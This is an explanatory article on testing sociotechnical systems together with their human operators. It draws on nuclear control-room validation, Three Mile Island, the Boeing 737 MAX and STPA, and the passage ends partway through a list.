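# Testing complex systems with their human operators: integration and validation in nuclear reactors and beyond

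## What is a sociotechnical system?

A sociotechnical system is one whose performance depends jointly on people, their organisation and technology. Nuclear power plants, airliners and hospitals are standard examples. Engineers can test the machinery on a bench, and instructors can examine the operators in a classroom, but in service the two work together. The nuclear industry has gone further than most in testing them together, and much of that testing concerns the control room.

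### Who runs a reactor

A small crew monitors and operates a whole nuclear plant from the reactor's control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, sets the standards for that crew, and its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) includes the usual posts for large reactors. A shift supervisor, who holds a senior operator's licence, must be on site whenever a reactor has fuel in it. Senior reactor operators direct the work, and reactor operators handle the controls. Auxiliary operators, who need no licence, do jobs out in the plant such as turning valves by hand and reading gauges. A shift technical advisor provides engineering knowledge for assessing accidents, though at some plants a senior operator also fills that post. The NRC also expects a plant to employ enough licensed people to fill five rotating shifts, so "the operator" of a reactor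 is several crews who take turns.

These numbers are fairly recent. Until the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American rules required only one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1980 the NRC began to require a senior operator in the control room at all times except in cold shutdown. Each site therefore needed at least two senior operators, because the shift supervisor had to be free to walk around the plant.

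The crew works alongside two kinds of automatic equipment. Control systems hold quantities such as pressure and water level near their set values, as a thermostat does with room temperature. When a measurement crosses a limit, protection systems shut the reactor down by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, or they start emergency cooling. People and machines can sometimes fill the same role. For instance, when a plant varies its output to follow demand on the grid, a person or system must be able to block a demand immediately. For the newest class of plants, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists automatic protection, automated control and the operator as alternatives for doing this.

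The work left to people is easiest to see when something breaks. Suppose the main pumps that send water to the steam generators stop. These are the vessels in which heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. The protection system shuts the reactor down and auxiliary pumps start, but the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, so the steam generators still need water. The crew monitors the water levels, works out why the main pumps stopped, and chooses the written procedure that fits. It then carries out the procedure, for example by opening a valve or adjusting a flow. If one of the auxiliary pumps has failed to start, the crew also has to deal with that, perhaps by sending someone to start it by hand.

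Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which the operator oversees automatic equipment and intervenes when needed, instead of steering the process from moment to moment. Social scientists noticed the change early. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Eric Trist (1981) recalled studies of chemical plants and power stations around 1960 which found that the worker now stood outside the technology, interpreting and adjusting it. His main task was to keep a complex system in a steady state, which required conceptual and perceptual skill more than strength or manual skill.

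Designers decide how much of the work should go to people. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, published in 2005, reviewers check that the division of functions gives personnel a role that "uses human strengths, avoids human limitations". Among these strengths, regulators count on the ability to cope with surprise. The staffing rules for the newest plants, in the eCFR, require owners to have engineering expertise available to the crew for "a situation not covered by procedures or training". Designers cannot write a control program for a situation nobody foresaw, so the crew has to handle it.

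### Where the idea came from

The idea that people and equipment form one system came from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for ways to raise industrial output without large capital spending. In the newly nationalised coal industry, productivity was not keeping pace with advancing mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent.

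Ken Bamforth, a trainee at the institute and a former miner, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported an unusual way of working in a new seam, the Haighmoor. Trist went to see it, and the two men began the research that led to their 1951 paper.

The background to that paper is a change in how miners cut coal. As Lund, Johansson and Lööw (2024) summarise it in *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology*, under the older "hand-got" method small groups with their own leaders worked at the coal face and knew the entire cycle of the job. The mechanised "longwall" method replaced them with teams of 40 to 50 men spread over three shifts and long distances. Each man had one specific task, and nobody could see the whole operation. Supervisors took over the coordination that the small groups had done themselves.

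In the Haighmoor seam, the miners had restored some of the old arrangement with more mechanisation. Better roof control had made shorter faces possible, and the men, with their union's support, proposed how to staff them. Groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves with little supervision. Trist remembered low absenteeism, few accidents and high output. The regional coal board did not want other pits to hear of it, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print. For that reason, the field's founding paper deals with the longwall method, which was going wrong, and barely covers the alternative that had impressed the researchers.

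Lund and colleagues write that productivity fell under the longwall method, while Trist says only that it did not rise in step with the machines. In either case, a critic could blame the geology or the new equipment. Trist and his colleagues addressed this objection better in a later study in the Durham coalfield, where they found teams of 40 to 50 men who worked a conventional longwall face but organised themselves and shared out the jobs. Output was 25 per cent higher than on a face with matching conditions, equipment and personnel, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as high. The 25 per cent figure deserves some caution because it comes from one comparison between working coal faces, reported by a man who had helped to found the approach. The comparison does support the more modest claim that the same machinery can perform quite differently when people organise their work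 around it differently, which is the claim that matters for testing.

Trist proposed treating a workplace as a socio-technical system, made up of people and equipment, whose results depend on how well the two fit together. In their 1963 book on the Durham pits, Trist, Higgin and colleagues applied the term to each production unit and traced the approach to the 1951 study. The original concern was productivity and the quality of working life. Safety engineers later adopted the concept, and they are concerned more with accidents caused by a poor fit than with bored workers.

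### What counts as one

*A Planning and Readiness Framework for Organisational Systems Change* (Kennedy, 2024) follows the International Council on Systems Engineering in defining a system as a combination of interacting elements that accomplishes a defined objective. Lund and colleagues quote a definition of a sociotechnical system in which the elements are "humans, machines, environments, work activities and organizational structures and processes". The organizational elements are easy to overlook, but two plants with identical reactors and equally able operators can still differ in how they plan maintenance or pass on information between shifts.

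A power station is a sociotechnical system because its safety depends on pumps and protection systems, on the crew's judgement, and on the staff who maintain the equipment. The federal training rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers electricians, mechanics and instrument technicians as well as operators. *Socioergonomics* (Boy, 2021) describes an aircraft as a machine system that includes human systems, namely its pilots and passengers. An autopilot can hold a course, but the pilots choose the course, talk to air traffic control and take over when it disconnects. In a hospital, a pump may deliver a drug at exactly the rate a nurse entered, but the patient is safe only if the doctor prescribed the right dose and the nurse entered it correctly. Trist thought hospitals had especially hard problems because they depend on technology and also exist to care for people.

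An electrical fuse, by contrast, contains a thin wire that melts when the current gets too high, which breaks the circuit. Nobody monitors the fuse or makes decisions for it while it is in service, and an engineer can learn nearly everything about its performance by passing current through a sample of fuses. Even so, someone chose its rating and someone will replace it, possibly with the wrong one. Kennedy notes that systems engineers generally regard all engineered systems as sociotechnical because people are involved at some point in their lives. If so, the label alone does not determine how to test a system. It is more useful to ask how much a system's performance *in operation* depends on what people do, which for a fuse is very little.

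### One valve, one light, one procedure, one operator

A small example makes the vocabulary of testing easier to follow. In the plant that has lost its main pumps, a valve in the auxiliary water line has to open. The control room has a switch that opens the valve and a light that comes on when the valve is open. A written procedure requires the operator to open the valve and then confirm that water is flowing.

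The valve, its motor, the switch and the light are *components*. Each has its own specification, and a technician can test each alone. For example, the valve must open against the full pressure of the pump, and the light must come on when current reaches it.

An *interface* is a place where two elements meet and something passes between them. Current passes from the switch to the motor, and a signal passes from the valve's position sensor to the light. Both interfaces join machine to machine. The *human-system interface* consists of the displays, alarms, controls and procedures through which people monitor and act on the machine, so here it includes the light, the switch and the page of instructions. An interface can be faulty even when the elements on both sides work. For example, if the procedure gives the valve one number and the label beside the switch gives another, the water may not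 flow even though the valve works and the operator can read both numbers.

People also have interfaces with each other. The reactor operator tells the senior operator that the valve is open. If the light stays dark, someone calls an auxiliary operator, who goes to the valve and reports its position. At the end of the shift, the outgoing crew has to tell the incoming crew that the valve has been sticking. Under the eCFR, a licensed operator who has not kept up the required hours on shift must practise this handover before returning to duty, by working at least 40 hours under supervision and carrying out all the required turnover procedures in that time.

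The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a lapse between people. On 14 October 1993, at the Byron plant in Illinois, the senior operator in charge of a control room for two reactors left for a routine tour. One reactor was shut down and the other was at full power. A shift foreman who did not usually work in that room took over as the only senior operator present, then left to investigate an equipment problem. For about 22 minutes the room had no senior operator. The reactor operators realised this only when an equipment operator called and asked for the person who had gone on the tour. An engineer could not have learned that this might happen by inspecting the switches and lights in the room.

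*Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (National Research Council, 2007) criticizes the habit of applying human factors methods, which fit equipment and tasks to people, only to specific elements of an interface. It calls this too narrow for complex systems that several teams in different places run together. A reactor, with its control room crew and field staff, is such a system.

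*Integration* means joining the parts so that they work as one system. Engineers connect the switch, motor, sensor and lamp, then check whether turning the switch opens the right valve and lights the right lamp. With an operator present, they can also check whether someone using the procedure can find the switch. They can do some of this with a mock-up, long before the plant exists.

People outside engineering often use the last two terms, verification and validation, as synonyms. *Verification* is checking that a design has the features its tasks and design rules require. The task here is to open the valve and confirm the flow, so the operator needs a switch, an indication of the valve's position and a flow gauge. A reviewer can check, without anyone operating the equipment, that the design includes all three, that the labels match the procedure and that the lettering is large enough to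 read.

*Validation* tests whether the system does what it is meant to do in the setting where people will use it. For the valve, that means putting a crew in a realistic simulator, stopping the main pumps and watching how the crew responds. Suppose the flow gauge exists and has the correct label, so the design passes verification, but the gauge is on a panel at the far side of the room. In the simulator, with alarms sounding and the supervisor asking for reports, the operator sees the light come on and puts off walking to the gauge. For several minutes, the operator doesn't notice that a second valve further along the pipe is shut and the steam generators are running dry, even though the light is correct and the operator has followed most of the procedure.

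The nuclear industry calls a test of the complete design *integrated system validation*. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues set out the method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation* (1997). They say the test should provide evidence "that the integrated design remains within acceptable performance envelopes", which for the example would include keeping enough water in the steam generators. They list four things that the test has to represent faithfully: the model of the plant, the human-system interface, the events, and the personnel. Personnel are therefore part of the design under test, along with the hardware and software. If the engineers who designed the panel operated it during the test, they would already know where the flow gauge was, so their success would be weak evidence about a crew that had learned the plant from a training course.

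Validation can also cover the make-up of the crew. The NRC's rules for the newest plants let an applicant propose its own minimum crew, with analysis to support the number. For NuScale's small reactor, the NRC staff accepted a plan with no dedicated shift technical advisor. Their reasons included the reduced reliance on operator actions, the design of the control room's interface, and the results of a validation test of the proposed staffing.

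## Why is testing the components separately not enough?

To validate a complete design, an applicant needs a realistic simulator and crews trained on the new plant. Component tests cost less and can start much earlier. O'Hara and colleagues write that complex systems historically counted as "validated" once their components had proved reliable and acceptable. They consider this inadequate because the parts of a plant affect each other and the crew affects all of them.

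### The argument from emergence

In a reactor, pumps, valves, automatic controls and operators all act on the same water. An operator may adjust one valve or change the state of a whole system. Each action by a person or machine changes the conditions under which the others then operate.

The next premise is that designers cannot foresee all of these interactions. O'Hara and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents however carefully people run them. Two traits, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts sit close together, share connections or feed back on each other, and that operators get much of their information indirectly. Tight coupling means that the process works in basically one way and needs several subsystems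 to change in step, so a deviation in one disrupts the others. Designers of such a plant plan responses in advance for the failures they consider most likely or most severe. The greatest threat comes from events that the designers did not anticipate and the crew has never faced.

Operators also have to infer what is going on, since they can't look into the reactor, and their inferences depend on the rest of the plant. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of alarms. Crews often disbelieve a true alarm at first, despite training to the contrary, perhaps because indicators fail more often than the process does. Improving one component can make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pump fails once a year and its alarm also sounds falsely once a year, so half the alarms are real. If engineers fit a better pump that fails once in ten years, only one alarm in eleven is real, and an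 experienced operator has good reason to suspect the alarm first. The crew may now respond more slowly when the pump does fail, even though the pump is better and the alarm is unchanged.

People also weigh goals against each other. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, the procedures called for an operator to cool the reactor by "feed and bleed", which means pumping water in and letting hot water out. The operator did not start it because it would have released radioactive water into the containment building, and the clean-up would have kept the plant shut for a long time. A reviewer who checked only that the procedure was correct and the pumps worked would have missed this reason.

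From these premises, O'Hara and colleagues conclude that a plant's performance emerges from the integration of its parts and may be hard to predict from the parts' properties. O'Hara and Wachtel give a shorter version of the argument in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, where they explicitly include personnel among the parts. Even if every subsystem achieves its objectives in isolation, "it cannot be assumed that the integrated system will achieve its objectives".

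The claim of emergence is fairly modest. Someone with a complete model of every interaction, including what each operator would think and do, could in principle calculate how the plant would behave, but nobody has such a model. Component tests are still worthwhile, since no crew can operate a valve that cannot open. But even a test of the whole plant can reveal only the interactions it happens to trigger, and O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that the number of plausible conditions is a problem for test designers.

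Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial safety for decades, explained why analysis on paper has the same problem. In a 1988 talk quoted by O'Hara and colleagues, he said that "accidents happen when system boundaries break down". An engineer who calculates the reliability of a pump draws a boundary around it and assumes that power and water arrive as specified. If something else crosses the boundary, those assumptions fail and the calculation is no longer valid. In the published version, *Coping Safely with Complex Systems* (1989), Rasmussen added that quantitative, deterministic models cannot capture complex systems that include human actors.

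### Three Mile Island

A breached boundary of this kind probably started the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Machines called polishers remove minerals from the water on its way to the steam generators, and compressed air opens and closes their valves. A faulty valve let water leak into the air system, as had happened at least twice before. The polishers' valves then closed suddenly, which probably stopped the main pumps.

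The pumps stopped just after 4 a.m., while the second of the plant's two reactors was near full power. At first the automatic equipment worked. The turbine shut down within seconds. Heat built up in the reactor's cooling water, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release some steam and water. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Emergency pumps meant to supply the steam generators started, and an operator noted that they were running.

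No water reached the steam generators, however, because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed. Two lights in the control room showed this, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. An operator found the closed valves and opened them after about eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it gave the crew another problem to work out.

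The relief valve caused the serious damage. It should have closed after 13 seconds, when the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, which meant only that the valve had been commanded to close. The operators assumed that it had shut, while the reactor's cooling water kept escaping through it.

The operators judged how much water was in the reactor mainly by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system that normally holds water with steam above it. About two minutes into the accident, low pressure triggered two large emergency pumps, which began forcing in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had been trained never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because they would then struggle to control its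 pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

With less water coming in and the relief valve still open, water in the reactor began to boil after five and a half minutes. Steam took up space in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose further even though the reactor was losing water. The crew took the rising level to mean there was too much water and began draining some off.

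Other evidence pointed to a leak, but the crew could explain much of it. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but it normally ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, and the relief valve had just opened. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The low pressure should have warned the crew, but even the plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived at 4:45, had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. Shortly after 5 a.m., the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The crew feared damage and turned the pumps off, as its training required. This stopped the forced flow through the core.

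At 6:22 someone closed a second valve in the same line as the stuck one, and the leak stopped. By then, more than a third of the cooling water had escaped. Soon afterwards as much as two thirds of the core was above the water, and parts of it probably reached 3,500 to 4,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

A relief valve did fail in the accident, but the crew could have kept the event minor by closing the second valve at once or leaving the emergency pumps running. Most of the other equipment involved would have passed a test on its own. The light went out when the power went off, as designed, and the pressurizer gauge was probably accurate. When the operators cut the flow of water, they were applying a rule from their training that suited most situations.

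In testimony that O'Hara and colleagues reproduce, one of the operators said that the instruments suited the accidents the designers had anticipated but led operators to wrong inferences in others. "Hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications," he added. After the accident, plants had to install better indications of core cooling, such as the water level in the reactor vessel itself, although these are also partly indirect.

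Testing the valve's indicator light alone could not have shown how operators would interpret it, but a test with operators would not necessarily have prevented the accident. The crew said they had never seen such a combination of events in the plant or in their training simulator. The test would have had to include a relief valve that stuck open while its light suggested it was closed, with a crew who did not know the failure was coming.

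### One valve, two displays

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a display can matter. Suppose a relief valve sticks open once in every 100 demands. In one control room, a light driven by a sensor on the valve shows its actual position, and crews notice and correct 95% of the failures. In another, the light shows only the command sent to the valve, and crews notice and correct 20%.

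Over 10,000 demands the valve sticks 100 times in each plant. Crews with the position display miss 5 of these failures, and crews with the command display miss 80. The probability of an uncorrected failure is therefore

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per demand with the position display, and

0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 per demand with the command display.

The second plant is 16 times worse with an identical valve. To match the first plant by improving only the valve, its owner would need one that sticks once in 1,600 demands instead of once in 100. A bench test can measure how often the valve sticks, but measuring what share of the failures crews miss requires testing crews with the display. The crew result applies only to that display, those procedures and operators with similar training.

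### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing put pilots in a simulator when it assessed a new control function for its 737 MAX airliner, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what the simulator tests left out.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, when either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the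 control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing examined what would happen if MCAS operated when it shouldn't. Its engineers made the simulator's stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a specific one, such as a faulty sensor.

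In Boeing's tests, pilots faced only the stabilizer problem. On the real flights, the faulty sensor reading that caused this problem also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. It also triggered warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots therefore had to recognise the stabilizer problem among several other alerts, each of which might call for a different checklist.

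This omission affected the design as well as the test. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act at once to relieve the force on the column, and follow a memorised procedure. On that basis it classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines the safety requirements a system must meet, so the assumption about pilots affected how much protection the equipment needed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and pilots evaluated it again in a simulator, but the classification stayed the same.

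Three crews then encountered the fault in service. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the crew kept countering the nose-down movements until the captain switched off the stabilizer's electric motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and flew to the destination trimming the aircraft by hand. The aircraft's next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the crew apparently did use the cutout switches to turn off the motor, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling the column to hold it level. Shortly before the crash, the motor was evidently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

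In an NTSB press release, the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between those assumptions and "the real-world experiences of these crews". He also noted that the agency had not analysed the pilots' actions in the accidents, and both investigations were still open at the time. Besides the inadequate testing, the design was questionable whatever pilots did, because the system could push the nose down on the reading of one sensor. Unlike at Three Mile Island, people had taken part in the test, but this did not help much because the failure they faced was simpler than the real one. One of the three crews in service kept control, so even a realistic test could have given a reassuring result if Boeing had run it with a single crew.

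The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of all the alerts that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond correctly. It saw a similar problem in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew work out that the airspeed probes were blocked.

### Can a human error rate fill the gap?

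A reliability engineer might doubt that testing needs a crew, because the failure rates of parts such as valves and the error rates of people could both go into a calculation. In *Incorporating Human Readiness Levels at Sandia National Laboratories*, See and Morris cite figures showing that people typically make three to seven errors an hour in normal conditions and up to 15 under stress, while a toggle switch fails once in a million hours.

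In the valve example, adding the 5% probability of human error to the 1% chance that the valve sticks gives 6%, which is 120 times the correct figure of 0.05%. The crew's mistake matters only when the valve has stuck, so a competent analyst would multiply the two probabilities, as the example does. The harder problem is finding the right probability of human error. An hourly error rate is little help because it combines slips that people correct in seconds with mistakes that uncover a reactor core. It also doesn't show how the chance of error depends on the display. In the example, the same people had a 5% chance of error with one light and an 80% chance with the other.

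Methods for estimating such numbers without a test have been slow to develop. Björn Wahlström, a Finnish systems analyst, surveyed the available models in the 1990s and concluded that none could accurately predict the performance of a sociotechnical system, partly because most dealt with single individuals and isolated tasks (Wahlström 1995, in *Modeling of Human-Machine Systems*). In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the aviation industry found that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB, which cites that study, thought more rigorous methods had probably appeared, but worried that they were still neither common nor required in certification. Researchers have since compared some predictions with the behaviour of real crews in simulators, which is a fairer test of the methods than these earlier assessments.

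Even good estimates for single tasks can mislead when combined, because one mistake can make another more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of crews are misled by the command light, and that 30% of crews would overlook a hot drain pipe if they had no other information. If the two mistakes were independent, 24% of crews would make both. But a crew that trusts the light already has an explanation for the hot pipe. If 90% of the misled crews dismiss the pipe, 72% of all crews make both mistakes, three times as many. The operators at Three Mile Island did explain away the hot pipe this way. An analyst can include the dependence once someone has noticed it, but people usually notice it by watching a crew or reading about an accident.

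Human error probabilities are still useful. Rasmussen objected to deterministic models, and a probability is not one. O'Hara and Wachtel propose using a plant's risk assessment, which contains such estimates, to select the operator actions and combinations of failures that a validation should cover. Testers have time to simulate only a few of the thousands of possible events, so a rough estimate of which human actions matter most is very useful for choosing among them, even when it is too uncertain to replace the test.

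### Are people components?

Other critics object to the word "component". See and Morris use it when they call the human "the largest error-generating component" in a system, and they report that people's errors account for up to 45% of nuclear accidents, 60% of aircraft accidents and 90% of road accidents. A component has a specification, and engineers expect it to behave the same way wherever it is installed, but people do not behave like that. The critics say that those who call people components will notice their errors and overlook everything else they do.

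Rasmussen supplied much of the evidence for this view. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he reported that he and his colleagues had often seen people cancel out a safety improvement by adapting to it in ways nobody had predicted. He also argued that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, because whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several under way. Even nuclear operators modify their procedures, often in ways that look rational given the workload and the time available. Investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule after an accident, which is a reason to be cautious about percentages like those See and Morris report.

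Adaptation can also be dangerous. Rasmussen analysed the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's equipment, its cargo, the number of passengers, the timetable and the docking procedure. Each was trying to save time or money in one part of the operation, and none could see how the decisions combined to reduce the margin of safety. A simulator test of the ferry's officers would probably not have exposed this, because people elsewhere in the shipping company and outside it made most of the decisions.

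At other times people make up for an equipment failure, as the first Lion Air crew did. Both happened at Three Mile Island in one morning. The operators cut off water that the reactor needed, and someone later thought to close the second valve, which the automatic equipment had left open.

See and Morris would agree that tests should include people. They call people "components" while arguing that engineers forget them until a system is in service. To correct this, they were exploring several ways to assess whether a technology is ready for people to use, including a separate readiness scale, a risk tool and a change to the existing scale for technical maturity. O'Hara and Wachtel also list personnel among the components when they argue against testing components separately. Calling people components does more harm when it encourages designers to specify how people will behave, as they would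 for a part. Boeing treated the pilot much like a part with a fixed response when it assumed that "the pilot will take immediate action."

The choice also affects what testers measure. If people were ordinary components, testers would only need to count their errors and check whether the plant stayed safe. O'Hara and Wachtel point out that skilled operators can often compensate for a poor design by taking on a heavy workload, so the plant may perform well in a test while the crew is close to its limit. The first Lion Air crew landed safely, and a tester who looked only at the outcome would have recorded a success. O'Hara and Wachtel therefore want a validation to measure the crew's workload and situation awareness as well as the state of the plant.

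## How are interfaces between people and machines found and tested?

The auxiliary water line described earlier had one switch, one light and one flow gauge, so its interfaces were easy to list. A control room has too many interfaces to find by inspection, and during design the room has not been built yet. Designers therefore start from what the plant has to achieve, then work out what jobs people must do and what equipment they need.

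In the United States, companies that want to build or modify a nuclear plant follow the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), which NRC staff use to review their plans. The current edition dates from 2012, and the NRC still referred to it in January 2026, when it issued new guidelines for interface design.

### Working down from the plant's goals

The work begins with an operating experience review. Applicants collect what went wrong and what went well at the plants that preceded the new design, and they interview people who have operated similar equipment. The NRC wants the interviews to cover specific events, including the loss of all feedwater, the water supplied to the steam generators. Applicants also have to consider the problems that emerged at Three Mile Island. They list the issues they find, and either record a solution for each one or enter it in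 a tracking system. One entry might be that water may not be reaching the steam generators even when a pump is running.

NuScale planned to run 12 small reactors from one control room. *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's safety evaluation of the design, explains that there was little operating experience with small modular reactors, so NuScale also studied other industries with similar ways of working.

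Functional requirements analysis breaks the plant's two goals, protecting the public and generating electricity, into functions. One branch of the NRC's example runs from ensuring safety to removing heat from the reactor, then to feed and bleed (one way of removing the heat), the pressure relief system, and finally a single relief valve. For each high-level function, designers state how the crew would know that it is needed, available, operating and achieving its purpose, and when it can stop.

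One example is the function of removing heat through the steam generators after the main pumps have stopped. The crew needs this function when the main flow is lost and the water level in the steam generators is falling. It is available if the auxiliary pumps have power and a water supply, operating if water is flowing, and achieving its purpose if the level recovers. At Three Mile Island, the running auxiliary pumps showed that the function was available, but not that it was operating.

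Function allocation then assigns each function to people, to automatic equipment or to both. The NRC describes five levels of automation. At the lowest level, people do everything by hand. In shared operation, automatic equipment does part of the job and people do the rest. In operation by consent, the equipment takes over when an operator tells it to. In operation by exception, it works on its own except in specified situations that require a person. The highest level is full automation.

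Tasks that need speed, repetition or precision are suited to automation. If something has to happen within seconds of a pump stopping, an operator is unlikely to notice and act in time. Tasks that need judgement are better left to people, and designers may also give the crew work to keep them aware of the plant and prevent boredom. Cost and existing practice also matter. These criteria can easily conflict, and the guidance gives no instructions for weighing them. Two of the methods in its reading list date from 1982 and 1983, and *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) covers efforts to update this part of the guidance.

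Regulations require control rooms in plants of the Three Mile Island type to provide both automatic and manual starting of auxiliary feedwater, and to display its flow. The pumps normally start automatically, with the operator as backup. This automation reduces how often the operator has to start the pumps, but it also adds an interface, because someone must now check whether the automatic start worked. NRC reviewers check that applicants have considered this monitoring as well as manual tasks.

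They also look at the crew's total workload, because a designer can justify every allocation separately and still leave the crew with too much to do at once. For NuScale, the NRC staff accepted more automation than other American plants use, partly because it kept the workload manageable with 12 reactors, but they noted that automation could also create new kinds of error.

### From a task to a display, a time limit and a procedure

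Task analysis identifies the requirements of each function that designers have assigned to people. The analyst begins with a plain narrative, such as this one for the backup start of auxiliary feedwater: the operator notices that the main pumps have stopped, checks whether the auxiliary pumps have started, starts one by hand if they have not, confirms that water is reaching the steam generators, and then keeps the level within limits.

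From the narrative, the analyst lists the equipment the operator needs. The operator needs an alarm to notice the event, an indication of the pumps' status to check them, and a switch to start one. Confirming the flow requires a gauge with a suitable range and precision, and controlling the level requires a level display and some way to adjust the flow. The analyst also records how many people the task takes, what they must know and whom they must talk to. If part of the work happens out in the plant, noise, heat and protective clothing matter too. When a company is modifying an existing control room, the NRC suggests looking at notes and other reminders that operators have added, because these may show that the old design did not meet their needs.

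Each important task also needs a time limit. Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident. They then estimate the time required by adding up the steps, including thinking, and allow a margin. As an invented example, suppose the steam generators hold enough water for 20 minutes. The operator takes 1 minute to notice the event, 3 to choose the procedure and see that the automatic start has failed, 1 to start a pump and 2 to confirm the flow. These steps take 7 minutes, leaving a margin of 13.

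If the switch fails, an auxiliary operator has to go to the pump, which adds 10 minutes. This brings the total to 17 minutes and leaves a margin of only 3, so an estimate that was 20% too low would use up the whole margin. A designer might then add a second way to start the pump from the control room. The estimates may come from interviews, mock-ups, computer models or panels of experts. The NRC asks applicants to guard against bias in the experts' judgements and to count only displays and controls that would still work in the accident.

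Procedure writers use the same analysis. Here they might instruct the operator to start an auxiliary pump if there is no auxiliary flow, check that the flow rises, and check the valves if it does not. The step depends on flow instead of pump status because the analyst found that flow was what mattered.

Applicants can't study every task this closely, so they identify the important human actions, the ones on which the plant's safety case relies. One source is the probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Suppose the main pumps stop once in 10 years, the automatic start fails once in 1,000 attempts, and crews then fail to start a pump by hand 5% of the time. The frequency of losing all feedwater is

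0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 per year, or once in 200,000 years.

If crews always failed, it would happen once in 10,000 years. Whether a factor of 20 makes the action important depends on how much this accident contributes to the plant's total risk.

The other sources are deterministic analyses, in which engineers assume that a particular accident happens and show that the plant can withstand it. Any operator action they rely on counts as important, however unlikely the accident is. So does any operator action they rely on when a shared fault disables several digital systems at once. NuScale's deterministic analyses relied on no operator actions, but its risk assessment identified two important ones. The NRC staff checked that the control room had the alarms, displays and controls for both, and that trained operators had completed them in the simulator within the times assumed in the risk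 assessment.

The list of important actions depends on the design, which should in turn make those actions easier, so applicants have to work through both more than once. The NRC expects a first version of the risk assessment early enough to influence the interface, with updates as the design develops.

### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

A task list describes what people are supposed to do, so it may leave out harmful things they might do for what seem good reasons. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how to look for these directly using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control.

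The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the environment, and which states of the system could lead to them. For a nuclear plant, one such state is a release of radioactive material. Engineers concentrate on the release because they can't control the wind that might carry it towards a city.

Next, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it. The controller chooses the commands using rules and a model of the process's state. For a human controller, the rules include procedures and the model is what the person believes is happening. In the feedwater example, the crew can command the pumps directly or through the automatic equipment, and they get feedback from the gauges. The diagram also includes the automatic equipment's own commands and feedback, so the analyst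 can see where the equipment and the crew might work against each other.

The analyst then examines each command. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous, and all of them can apply to auxiliary feedwater:

- Nobody gives a command that safety requires. The crew might assume that the automatic start has worked.
- Someone gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, such as sending water to a steam generator with a broken steam line, which could cool the reactor too quickly.
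- The command comes too early or too late, for example after the steam generators have boiled dry.
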